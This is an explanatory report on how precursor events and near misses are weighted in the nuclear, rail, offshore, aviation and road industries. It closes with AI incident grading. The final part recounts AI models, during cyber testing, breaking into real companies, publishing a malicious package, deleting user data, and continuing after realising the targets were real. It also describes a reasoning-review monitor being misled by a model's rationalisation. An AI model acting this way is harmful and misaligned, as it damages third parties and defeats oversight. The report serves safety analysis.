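Carvalho and Melo found that assessors agreed less on the final risk level than on the judgements that go into it, which suggests that errors in those judgements don't usually cancel. Alpha was between 0.25 and 0.5 for the severity of the harm, slightly lower for likelihood and the other inputs, and below 0.3 for the resulting risk level. This is only indirect evidence about ERC, because assessors using ordinary matrices judge how likely the harm is, not which barriers remain. A direct test would need several assessors to answer ERC's two questions separately for the same events, to show whether those who imagine a worse outcome also rate the barriers as stronger.

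### Benchmark exercises among nuclear analysts

The nuclear industry has tested its analysts more thoroughly, especially in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran four benchmark exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and accident sequences, in which teams worked on the same problems (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). Fifteen teams from 11 countries took part in the human-error exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). At first the teams chose different human failures to analyse, which made their numbers hard to compare. The organisers needed three rounds to define the problem tightly enough.

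Two later projects compared analysts' predictions with what reactor crews did in a simulator. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes both. In the International Study, 14 crews dealt with simulated accidents, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at specified tasks. The US Study had four crews and nine teams of analysts, and *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports it in full. The table shows how far apart the teams' estimates were for a single task. The figures for the International Study leave out the highest and lowest estimates for each task.

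| Study | Task | Highest estimate ÷ lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| International | Responding to a broken steam generator tube | 30 to 100 |
| International | Responding to a loss of feedwater | About 10 |
| US | Most tasks | 10 to 30 |
| US | The easiest task | About 1,000 |

The easiest task in the US Study was a routine response to a broken tube, for which crews had two to three hours. Every team ranked it as the easiest, but their probability estimates for it ranged over a factor of about 1,000 because of two outliers.

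Rankings were not always so consistent. In the International Study, the order of the tasks differed from one method to another. Some teams gave all the tasks nearly the same probability, even though no crew failed some of them and most crews failed others. In another project, ASSURANCE, seven European teams separately assessed an ammonia storage plant. They also ranked the hazards differently, although they agreed on the most important ones.

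No method in the International Study gave consistently higher or lower estimates than the others. The differences changed from task to task, so a user could not correct for them with a fixed adjustment, such as dividing one team's estimates by five.

### Where the analysts went wrong together

The teams made the same mistake of underestimating how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. In one tube-rupture scenario, a relief valve stayed partly open, and the crew had five minutes to order a backup valve closed. The indicator correctly showed the relief valve open for half the crews, none of whom failed. For the other half, it wrongly showed the valve closed, as at Three Mile Island. Most teams recognised that the false reading made the task much harder, but many of their estimates were still below the plausible range that the organisers calculated from the crews' results.

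A loss-of-feedwater scenario had a similar trap. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the level indicators had stuck just above 12%, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never start the cooling. Nearly all the teams gave this task a failure probability above 0.1, and many of those estimates were still too low.

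On the next task, the teams erred in the opposite direction. Crews that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling had a second one, 25 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. Many teams assumed that a crew that had failed once would be more likely to fail again, and none assumed that it would be less likely. In practice, the crews started the cooling shortly after missing the first deadline. An analyst estimating a conditional probability for a near miss has to make the same kind of judgement about what one failure implies about the chance of another.

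Close agreement between teams does not prove that their estimates are accurate. In the US Study, eight of the nine teams gave estimates well within a factor of ten of each other for one task, and two gave exactly the same figure. No crew faced that task, because it arose only if a crew failed to shut down the reactor by hand, and every crew shut it down.

Simulator tests can show when assessors have badly underestimated the chance of failure on hard tasks, but they can't check small probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, that rules out failure probabilities above about 0.1 but leaves a plausible range spanning three orders of magnitude. The estimated crew-error probability for the clogged strainer at Duane Arnold, about 0.001, is far too small to test this way. The organisers also made some scenarios much harder than those in ordinary PRAs and sometimes set stricter deadlines, so the failure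 rates don't describe normal operation.

### What this means for nuclear weights

Hunter's analysis of the Duane Arnold storm used a human reliability method called SPAR-H. In the US Study, two or three teams applied each method, and the teams using SPAR-H agreed with each other somewhat less than the teams using other methods did. With so few teams, this is weak evidence against SPAR-H in particular, but better evidence that different analysts can get different answers from the same method.

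A disagreement about crew error doesn't change the weight by the same factor, because crew error is only one part of the calculation. When Hunter multiplied the probability of errors in using the portable FLEX equipment by five, the storm's CCDP only slightly more than doubled.

When regulators and operators disagree, as when INPO objected that the 1982 accident rate was 30 times too high, a large gap is not in itself a sign of bias. Even analysts with no stake in the answer differed by a factor of 30 or more over single tasks. Bias would be more likely if the operator's figures were lower in nearly every case, because honest disagreement should sometimes go the other way.

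### Knowing that the event ended well

Assessors almost always know how an event ended before they score it. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias). They also tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was due to luck (outcome bias). Both biases make the weight of a near miss too low, because the escape seems to have been likely all along and the people involved seem to have handled the risk well.

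Some official severity grades depend on the outcome. A runway incursion is an event in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Authorities grade its severity mainly by how close the two parties came to each other, according to Stroeve, van Doorn and colleagues (2015) in *A risk-based framework for assessment of runway incursion events*. If a pilot crosses a runway without permission, that distance may depend on whether the other aircraft started its take-off ten seconds earlier or later, so the same mistake can get a mild grade or a severe one. *Strengthening air traffic safety management* (Stroeve, Som and colleagues, 2016) argues for grading such events by their risk instead.

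Near misses can also make people more willing to take risks. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project that ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who learned of earlier near misses felt less danger and so chose riskier options than people who did not.

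A good outcome justifies some reassurance, but usually very little. Suppose an assessor thinks a kitchen sprinkler fails 5% of the time, based on one failure in 20 past fires. If the sprinkler works in the next fire, the record becomes one failure in 21, and the estimate should fall to about 4.8%, which is far too small a change to justify feeling that the kitchen is now safe.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling to study how people respond to near misses. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, they underestimated the danger and took more risk. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, they were more inclined to take precautions.

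The wording of an event report could therefore affect the weight. "The second generator started as designed" and "only one generator was left" can both be true of the same storm, but the first is more reassuring. The NRC's Failure Memory Approach partly protects against this, because it doesn't let the analyst treat a successful barrier as certain to work. But the analyst must still estimate how likely the crew was to succeed, usually knowing that it did. One precaution would be to give an assessor only the facts up to the recovery, and ask for the failure probabilities before revealing the ending. This wouldn't be possible for an event that everyone in the industry has heard about.

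Experience may bring both better judgement and more tolerance of risk. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues compared expert helicopter pilots with candidate pilots and found that the experts' ranking of risks matched the true frequencies more closely. But pilots with more flying hours tended to choose riskier options. Having completed many flights safely could be one reason, although the correlation doesn't establish it.

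### What improves agreement

Clear definitions seem to help assessors agree. In Carvalho and Melo's study, more than 80% of severity answers agreed for three of the six risks under the two simplest methods. They attribute this to clearer descriptions of the categories. Likelihood was harder to judge consistently. The severity result suggests that a scheme should describe what "limited" or "minimal" barriers look like for each type of event.

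The evidence on training comes mostly from studies of how people classify accident causes, not how they weight near misses. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) tested a standard list of human causes with 125 safety professionals, who applied it consistently. Their consistency depended partly on training and on how closely they kept to the framework. But *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* found low agreement on HFACS categories in military air traffic control, among both controllers and human factors specialists. A small organisation that uses a structured form on its own incidents can still get inconsistent answers.

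Feedback may also help assessors agree. In the International Study, the teams discussed how the crews had handled the broken tube before making predictions about lost feedwater, and the gap between teams fell from a factor of 30–100 to a factor of about 10. But the feedwater scenarios involved one task with two deadlines, whereas the tube scenarios involved a series of different tasks, so the second round may have been easier to predict consistently.

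Averaging several independent assessors reduces the part of the error that differs from person to person. If *r* is the reliability of one assessor, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between events, the reliability of the average of *n* assessors is

*n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If we use an alpha of 0.3, the top of Carvalho and Melo's range, as a rough value for *r*, the average of four assessors' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.63, and the average of ten about 0.81. Ten assessors per event is realistic for a few serious events each year but not for thousands of routine reports.

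The choice of average also matters when estimates are far apart. If one assessor says 0.1 and another says 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.05, while the average on a logarithmic scale is 0.01. If each assessor is equally likely to be right, the expected value is about 0.05, and that is the right figure to add to a total. But almost all of it comes from the higher estimate, so a single careless high estimate can dominate the result.

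Averaging can't remove an error that the assessors share. Nearly all the teams in the International Study saw that the stuck level indicators would cause trouble, but so many underestimated how much that their average would probably have been too low.

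## Weights taken from accident records, measurement and simulation

Checking assessors' weights against data can sometimes reveal a mistake that they all make, which comparing assessors with one another can't do. In some industries, analysts try to take the weights directly from data, using records of past accidents, measurements of how close two vehicles came, or simulations of what would have followed. Most of these weights still involve some judgement, and some that look like statistics rest largely on models and expert opinion.

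### Precursors on Britain's railways

Collisions and derailments are rare in Britain, so RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, tracks the events that can lead to them. It developed its Precursor Indicator Model around two decades ago, according to its *Tracking tends in train accident risk using an interactive dashboard*. The model has 60 precursors, and according to RSSB's *Network Rail and risk groups use PIM to track train accident risk*, 44 of them are updated from the industry's incident database. They include objects on the line, faulty structures, poor grip between wheel and rail, and signals passed at danger (trains running past a red signal).

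RSSB calibrates the model against a larger one, the Safety Risk Model, as RSSB's *An Overview of The Precursor Indicator Model* notes. The larger model estimates the harm from each kind of hazardous event on the railway, using past incidents where there are enough of them. In outline, a weight of this kind is a simple ratio:

weight = expected harm per year from accidents that begin with the precursor ÷ number of such precursors per year

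Suppose, with invented figures, that a type of precursor occurs 300 times a year and leads to accidents that kill 0.6 people a year on average. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.002 deaths. If 240 occur the following year, the estimated risk falls to 0.48 deaths a year.

Collier's *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model* explains that the harm includes injuries, with 10 major injuries scoring the same as one death, and that RSSB scales past events to allow for growing traffic. RSSB also tracks how often each precursor leads to a train accident, so it can correct a weight when that rate changes. The results show that much of the risk from train accidents falls on members of the public, particularly at level crossings, and not on passengers or staff.

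A ratio like this is an average over a whole class of events, so it would give the same weight to a train that stopped a metre beyond a red signal and one that stopped across a junction in front of an express. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, has separate tools for managing the risk from signal over-runs, and RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis* lists these among the tools that rely on the Safety Risk Model for calibration. Agreement between these tools is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. If the Safety Risk Model overstates the harm from a derailment, every weight that depends on that estimate will be too high.

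### Norway's offshore weights

Norway's offshore regulator weights each precursor by the number of deaths expected from it. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, traces the scheme to a dispute in the late 1990s, when trade unions and the authorities feared that offshore work was becoming more dangerous and company managers said safety had never been better. Major accidents had killed more than 170 people between 1970 and 1985, 123 of them in the Alexander Kielland accident of 1980, but had since become too rare to settle the dispute. Vinnem, who helped develop the method, says both sides quickly accepted its first results, published in 2001.

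Petroleumstilsynet's *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (the regulator has since changed its name to Havtil) gives the formula:

*R* = Σ *n* × *v*

Here *n* is the number of precursors of one type on one type of installation, *v* is the weight for that combination, and the sum runs over all combinations. The weight comes from the ends of an event tree:

*v* = Σ Pr(outcome | precursor) × deaths in that outcome

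For example, if a leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion that kills three people, that outcome adds 0.003 to the leak's weight. Unlike the NRC's weights, these weights combine the likelihood of harm with its size. The regulator divides the total by the hours worked offshore.

Havtil's *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel* states that no source of data exists for the expected deaths per precursor, so Havtil cannot take its weights from accident records. It relies mainly on 23 risk analyses of individual installations, dating from 2010 to 2019, and fills the gaps with its own specialists' judgement. The table gives some of the weights for fixed production platforms.

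| Precursor | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Oil or gas leak of 0.55 kg per second | 0.0022 |
| Oil or gas leak of 5.5 kg per second | 0.014 |
| Oil or gas leak of 30 kg per second | 0.12 |
| Well-control incident, lowest level | 0.0015 |
| Well-control incident, middle level | 0.0075 |
| Shallow gas | 0.037 |
| Serious shallow gas | 0.56 |
| Fire not fed by oil or gas | 0.02 |
| Passing ship on collision course, radar monitoring | 0.0012 |
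| Passing ship on collision course, no radar monitoring | 0.0081 |

For leaks, Havtil has a physical quantity to work with, the leak rate. Its weights used to jump at 1 kg and 10 kg per second, where one size class ended and the next began. Now the weight rises steadily with the rate. Up to 5.5 kg per second, a leak of *x* kg per second on a staffed installation gets

weight = 0.0023*x* + 0.0009

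A leak of 0.9 kg per second therefore scores 0.0030 and one of 1.1 kg per second scores 0.0034. Under fixed classes, the second would have scored about six times as much as the first. The aviation matrices have similar jumps at every column boundary and no measured quantity that could smooth them.

Havtil describes its leak weights as averages of the values it lists from the risk analyses. For staffed installations, though, the weights are 1.4 to 2.2 times the averages of the listed values, which are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.09 for small, medium and large leaks. This hardly affects how leaks rank against each other, but it gives them more weight relative to other precursors.

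The weight for a well-control incident, in which the crew loses some control over the pressure in a well, is the product of two estimates. The first is the expected number of deaths from a blowout, which comes from the risk analyses and is about 0.75 on a fixed platform. The second, which makes this a precursor weight, is the probability that the incident becomes a blowout. Havtil's drilling specialists use their judgement to estimate this probability at 0.002 for the lowest level of incident, 0.01 for the middle level and 0.05 for shallow gas, which lies close to the seabed. Multiplying 0.002 by 0.75 gives the weight of 0.0015 in the table.

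### Disagreement between the risk analyses

The analyses differ most on collisions with vessels that serve the oil field, such as supply ships. Petroleumstilsynet lists 18 estimates of the expected deaths per collision, ranging from about 0.001 to 24.9, a factor of more than 20,000. Real differences between installations and the analysts' assumptions both contribute to this range. Several analysts assumed that a structure could withstand an impact of 14 megajoules. Engineers who examined one of these structures in detail in 2019 found that it could withstand 60 megajoules.

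The regulator concluded that many of the estimates were too pessimistic and adopted a middle value, 0.36, for the worst type of collision. The mean was about 3.7, ten times as high, and would be the right figure for calculating a total if all 18 analyses were sound. Choosing the middle value makes sense only if the highest estimates are wrong. The 2019 calculation suggests that they are, but doesn't prove it for the other installations.

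New evidence can also change a weight sharply. A passing ship counts as a precursor if, for instance, it is heading into an installation's safety zone and nobody has contacted it 25 minutes before it could hit. In 2020 the regulator cut the weight of such events by 85% for every type of installation except floating production units. It then applied all the new weights to every year back to 2000, so the revision would not look like a sudden improvement in safety. The NRC's weights are not consistent across years in this way, because its analysts began including earthquakes and high winds only in recent years.

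### Thirty-two events and no major accident

Havtil (2026) counts 32 precursors on offshore installations in 2025, the same number as in 2024. Five were leaks, all below 1 kg per second, so their combined weight is at most about 0.016 expected deaths. A single serious shallow-gas event on a fixed platform would weigh at least 35 times as much as all five. Havtil assesses especially serious events individually. In the one such event in 2025, water mixed with gas surged onto the drill floor during a cutting operation, and the gas spread through several areas. Because single events can dominate a year's total, Havtil also publishes a three-year average.

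Havtil can hardly test the weights against accidents because, by its definition, there has been no major accident on a Norwegian installation since 1990. Only one event in the weighted categories has killed anyone since 2005. A wave broke the windows of the COSL Innovator rig in 2015, killing one person. Expected deaths are especially hard to check because most of them come from rare accidents that kill many people. If the true figure were 0.5 deaths a year, all from accidents that kill 50, there would be one accident per century on average and an 82% chance of none in 20 years. If the risk were five times as high, the chance of none in 20 years would still be 37%.

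Vinnem notes that the scheme's total excludes leaks below 0.1 kg per second because the developers thought they could not cause a major accident, and suggests that this assumption may need another look. The total also excludes helicopter incidents. An expert group sorts the most serious of these by whether no barrier, one barrier, or two or more barriers remained, much as an aviation assessor would.

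### The American runway metric

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved from grading runway incursions by distance towards weighting them by risk. Flight Safety Foundation's *Re-Evaluating* describes a study, done for the FAA, that recommended grading each incursion by the risk of the situation in which it began.

In October 2019 the FAA adopted the Surface Safety Metric as its main measure of runway safety. According to the FAA's *Runway Safety*, the metric covers all relevant types of event in the runway environment, not only incursions. The FAA uses modelling to assign each outcome a risk weight based on how near the event came to a death. The same scale covers aircraft damage, injuries and deaths.

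Putting accidents and near misses on one scale lets the metric respond to real harm as well as narrow escapes, but it also makes the weights harder to test. If a fatal collision adds a lot to the total, the total will tend to rise in years with accidents even if the near-miss weights are useless. A fair test would add up the weighted near misses alone and check whether that sum predicted accidents in later years.

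### Measuring how close road users came

Road-safety researchers can directly measure how close a near miss came to a crash, because cameras and vehicle sensors record where everyone was at each moment. Two common measures reach zero in a crash. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

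Counting the moments when time-to-collision fell below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds gives a number of near misses but no crash probability. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) makes this point and describes extreme value theory as the way to estimate that probability. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a very rare flood from a few decades of river levels. A road-safety analyst fits a curve to the closest near misses and extends the curve to zero seconds, where a crash would occur.

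*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes the advantages of this approach over older methods, which assumed a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. The analyst doesn't need that ratio, or any accident data, because the approach estimates the probability of a crash from how much the near misses vary. In 2006 Songchitruksa and Tarko used it to relate post-encroachment times at city junctions to right-angle collisions.

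In one version, the analyst divides the recording into equal blocks, such as hours, and keeps only the closest near miss in each. The analyst puts a minus sign in front of each time-to-collision, so that larger numbers are more dangerous and a crash is at zero. In words, the crash risk is the probability that the most dangerous moment in a block reaches zero or goes beyond it. In symbols, if *Z* is that moment and *G* is the fitted extreme value distribution,

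*R* = Pr(*Z* ≥ 0) = 1 − *G*(0)

*N* = (*T* ÷ *t*) × *R*

where *t* is the number of hours that *R* covers, *T* is the number of hours in a year, and *N* is the predicted number of crashes a year. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a calculation of this form. The distribution has three parameters:

*G*(*z*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ reflects how close a typical hour's worst moment comes, the scale σ reflects how much that closeness varies from hour to hour, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail of the curve falls off.

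Suppose the typical worst moment in an hour is 1.5 seconds from a collision (μ = −1.5) and the scale is 0.3 seconds. With these invented figures, the predicted chance of a collision varies widely with ξ, which sets the shape of the tail.

| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| −0.1 | 8.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.85 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 hours of recordings, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.07, so it would be hard to distinguish neighbouring rows from the data. In the last row, the fitted curve ends exactly at zero seconds, which would mean that a crash is impossible at that junction.

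### Weights for single near misses on the road

The other version gives something closer to a precursor weight. The analyst sets a threshold, such as 1 second, and fits a curve to every near miss closer than that. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) prefers this version because the block method can waste data by throwing away all but the worst moments. If *d* is the distance in seconds from the threshold to a collision, and *s* is the scale of the fitted curve, then

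Pr(crash | closer than the threshold) = (1 + ξ*d*/*s*)^(−1/ξ)

With a threshold of 1 second, a scale of 0.2 and ξ = −0.1, the result is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. For events that came within half a second, the same curve gives about 1 in 58. These are conditional probabilities like those in an event tree, but the analyst doesn't have to list the barriers or guess how often they fail.

*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains both versions more plainly, as ways to estimate long-run crash frequency from a short period of observation. The data increasingly come from the vehicles themselves. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* reviews work by Anis and colleagues, who in 2025 estimated crash risk in real time using times-to-collision from automated vehicles' sensors on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix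 and Los Angeles. In 2026 they extended the method to whole road corridors and added near misses between vehicles and fixed objects.

### Checking predicted crashes

Predictions are easier to check for road traffic than for reactors or oil platforms, because a city has enough crashes to compare them with. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* measures accuracy in three ways. The hit rate is the percentage of predictions that fall within the confidence interval around each junction's actual yearly crashes. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between predicted and actual crashes, and the root mean square error gives large differences extra weight.

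A high hit rate is weaker evidence of accuracy when each junction has few crashes. If a junction had three crashes in a year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so predictions of 1 and of 8 would both be hits. If it had none, any prediction up to 3.7 would be a hit. Pooling junctions makes the test much stricter. For 100 junctions with 300 crashes between them, the interval for the total runs from about 267 to 336. A method that predicted twice the true number everywhere, for example, could score well junction by junction and still fail the pooled test badly.

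### Where extrapolation fails

The method assumes, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* states, that behaviour is smooth enough for analysts to extend the pattern to levels nobody has observed. This may not hold if near misses and crashes have different causes. For example, if most near misses involve drivers who see the danger late and brake hard, while most crashes involve drivers who never see it, a curve fitted to near misses would give little information about crashes, however many near misses the cameras recorded.

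Near misses also come in clusters. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* examined a change to traffic signals that gives pedestrians a head start, and found that each post-encroachment time depended partly on the one before. It corrected for this with a Markov chain, a model in which each value depends on the previous one. Without such a correction, ten cars turning closely behind the same group of pedestrians count as ten separate pieces of evidence, and the estimate looks more certain than it is.

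Multiplying by *T*/*t* to scale the recording up to a whole year assumes that the recorded hours are typical. If the cameras ran only on dry weekday afternoons, the prediction omits the risk from icy roads and drunk drivers at night. Analysts can let the curve's parameters vary with traffic or other conditions, but only for conditions they have recorded.

Time-to-collision also measures only closeness. A car that nearly touches another at walking pace may get the same value as one that nearly hits a cyclist at 80 kilometres an hour, so a weight for expected harm must also account for speed and the type of road user.

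### Replaying a driverless car's near misses

When a test driver takes over from a driverless car, no one sees what the car would have done. To find out, developers replay the moment in simulation, let the software keep driving, and compute whether a crash would have followed and how severe. Waymo's 2020 paper on its public-road safety record reported contacts simulated this way alongside actual ones.

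A replay starts from the recorded positions and speeds. The developer then has to model how everyone else would have reacted, because the recording shows only what they did after the human took over. If the simulated car hits something, the developer can estimate the injuries from the speed and direction of the impact and the type of road user.

A single replay shows only whether a crash occurs, so the developer can repeat it many times with different reactions to get a weight between 0 and 1. For example, if another driver brakes after a slightly different delay in each of 1,000 runs and 30 runs end in a crash, the weight is 0.03. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* describes a related method, in which researchers add variation to models of drivers' behaviour to estimate how often crashes occur.

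The NRC's analysts would give a test driver who took over successfully the usual chance of failing, but a replay removes the driver, which amounts to setting that chance to 1. If a test driver would miss one such danger in 50, a takeover with a simulated crash probability of 0.03 had a 0.0006 chance of ending in a crash during the test. The 0.03 figure is the relevant one for deciding whether the car can run without a driver, and the 0.0006 figure for judging how dangerous the testing was.

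Nobody can check whether an individual simulated crash would have happened, because the test driver took over. But a developer can test whether the simulator reproduces real events in which nobody took over, including crashes. Once cars run without test drivers, the developer can also compare the actual rate of contacts with the rate the simulations predicted, provided the software and roads are still similar.

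Researchers also simulate whole streams of traffic and apply extreme value theory to the resulting near misses, as *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* does with a machine-learning model of road users. This lets planners assess a junction before it is built. But the simulated drivers have to make realistic mistakes, and a model that imitates ordinary driving well may still get rare mistakes wrong.

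### How much data a weight needs

An analyst who bases weights on data alone needs many events, a measurable distance between each event and the harm, and enough accidents to check the result. Ten accidents are roughly the minimum for a useful check. If ten occur, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the analyst can tell whether the summed weights are right to within about a factor of two. If each event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the analyst needs about 10,000 events to see ten accidents. A busy city's cameras might record that many near misses in weeks, but Norway's offshore industry, with 32 events a year, would need more than 300 years.

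Road traffic comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Britain's railways have many precursors but few train accidents, and RSSB makes up for this with a larger risk model. Norway's regulator can measure a leak in kilograms per second but has no comparable measure of how close a well came to a blowout, so its specialists supply the probability.

The distance also has to reflect how dangerous the event was. Havtil's leak rate probably does, since a larger leak feeds a larger fire. The distance between two aircraft on a runway is just as easy to measure, but it can depend heavily on luck.

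Collecting data for longer helps only if the system stays much the same. Ten accidents spread over 50 years may involve equipment that no longer exists and crews who trained under different rules. An analyst who uses only recent accidents avoids this problem but may have none to count.

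## How AI incidents and near misses are graded in 2026

Researchers, companies and governments record AI incidents in large numbers, but none of the main grading schemes estimates how likely an event was to lead to much worse harm. Most grade events by the harm they caused, and a few also consider the harm they could have caused. Four break-ins that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are a useful test of these schemes because they did real but limited damage.

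### Four break-ins during testing

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In one type of exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems instead. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises, which all came from the same outside partner, connected to it. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models.

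In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. The repository removed the package within about an hour. The model was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

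Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It didn't stop in any of the runs after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this the most serious impact of the first three cases. In the third case, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, looked for others online and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it realised the company was real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has studied it in less depth but doesn't consider it more severe than the others.

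The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found the first three cases that month by searching about 141,000 transcripts, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. A fourth case turned up in August in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's August 2026 update, mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test that deliberately gave it internet access.

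In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. For example, when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet.

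Anthropic rated the three models it studied in depth from green to red on several behaviours, such as how they treated evidence that the target was real, and called these ratings subjective. The ratings measure conduct rather than actual harm, potential harm or how close an incident came to catastrophe. A model can behave very badly where it can do little damage, or behave well and still cause a disaster by mistake.

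The assessment also tested the barriers that had been missing. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a second type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that the environment was simulated. This resembles a common-cause failure, since the same mistaken argument undermined both the model's caution and the monitor.

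### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The break-ins count as incidents under almost any definition, but a similar event without harm might not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI *incident* as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm, and an AI *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these terms with others in use and notes that the OECD's incident monitor treats near misses as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead counts near misses as incidents and reserves "hazard" for an underlying condition of the system.

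If the repository had blocked the Mythos 5 package before anyone installed it, that part of the case would have been a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under Wei and Heim's. Anyone comparing totals from different sources has to check which definition each one uses. The OECD's word "plausibly" requires a judgement about how close an event came to causing harm, but the answer is only yes or no. An event with a one in three chance of causing harm and one with a one in 10,000 chance could both be hazards.

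The largest public collection, the AI Incident Database, accepts near-harms and alleged harms as well as confirmed ones. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds a severity grade to its records. A language model reads the reports of each incident and grades the harm from 1 to 5 in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy:

| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
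| 1 | Negligible | Little or no noticeable effect |
| 2 | Minor | Limited and easily put right |
| 3 | Substantial | Significant enough to need intervention |
| 4 | Severe | Serious and possibly lasting |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Widespread and possibly irreversible, including deaths |

These grades measure actual harm. Only one incident in the tracker has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. Grades for toxic and malicious content have risen over the past seven years, which could reflect worse incidents or a change in which incidents people report.

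*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a newer collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, works in a similar way. It gathers users' reports of misbehaving AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from public posts, and a language model labels them. Of 3,607 reports, it grades 41% as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic behavior, so the percentages don't describe agents in general.

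A safety analyst would most want a weight for the "negligible" group. The label means "no real damage", so it can cover both an agent that made a pointless edit and one that somebody stopped just before it erased a company's records. A weight based on the remaining barriers would separate the two.

### A framework for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues propose a way to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria, and the result is to escalate the incident, send other countries an alert, or take no action:

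1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the system within the scope of the rules?
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. Has it caused harm at grade 4 or 5 on the MIT scale?
6. Does stopping its spread require international coordination?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed weak protection elsewhere?

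Three conditions trigger immediate escalation, even if no harm has occurred. The first is that an AI system gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that somebody stole the parameters of a dangerous model (the learned numbers that make it work) and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. The third is that a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. AI developers usually call parameters "weights", but these are unrelated to the weights of precursors.

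Gomez and colleagues chose these conditions partly because severe harm is likely if nobody acts. They therefore judged closeness to catastrophe once for each type of event, and assessors don't estimate it again for each event. Norway's offshore regulator also gives every event of a given type the same weight, but it publishes a number that others can dispute.

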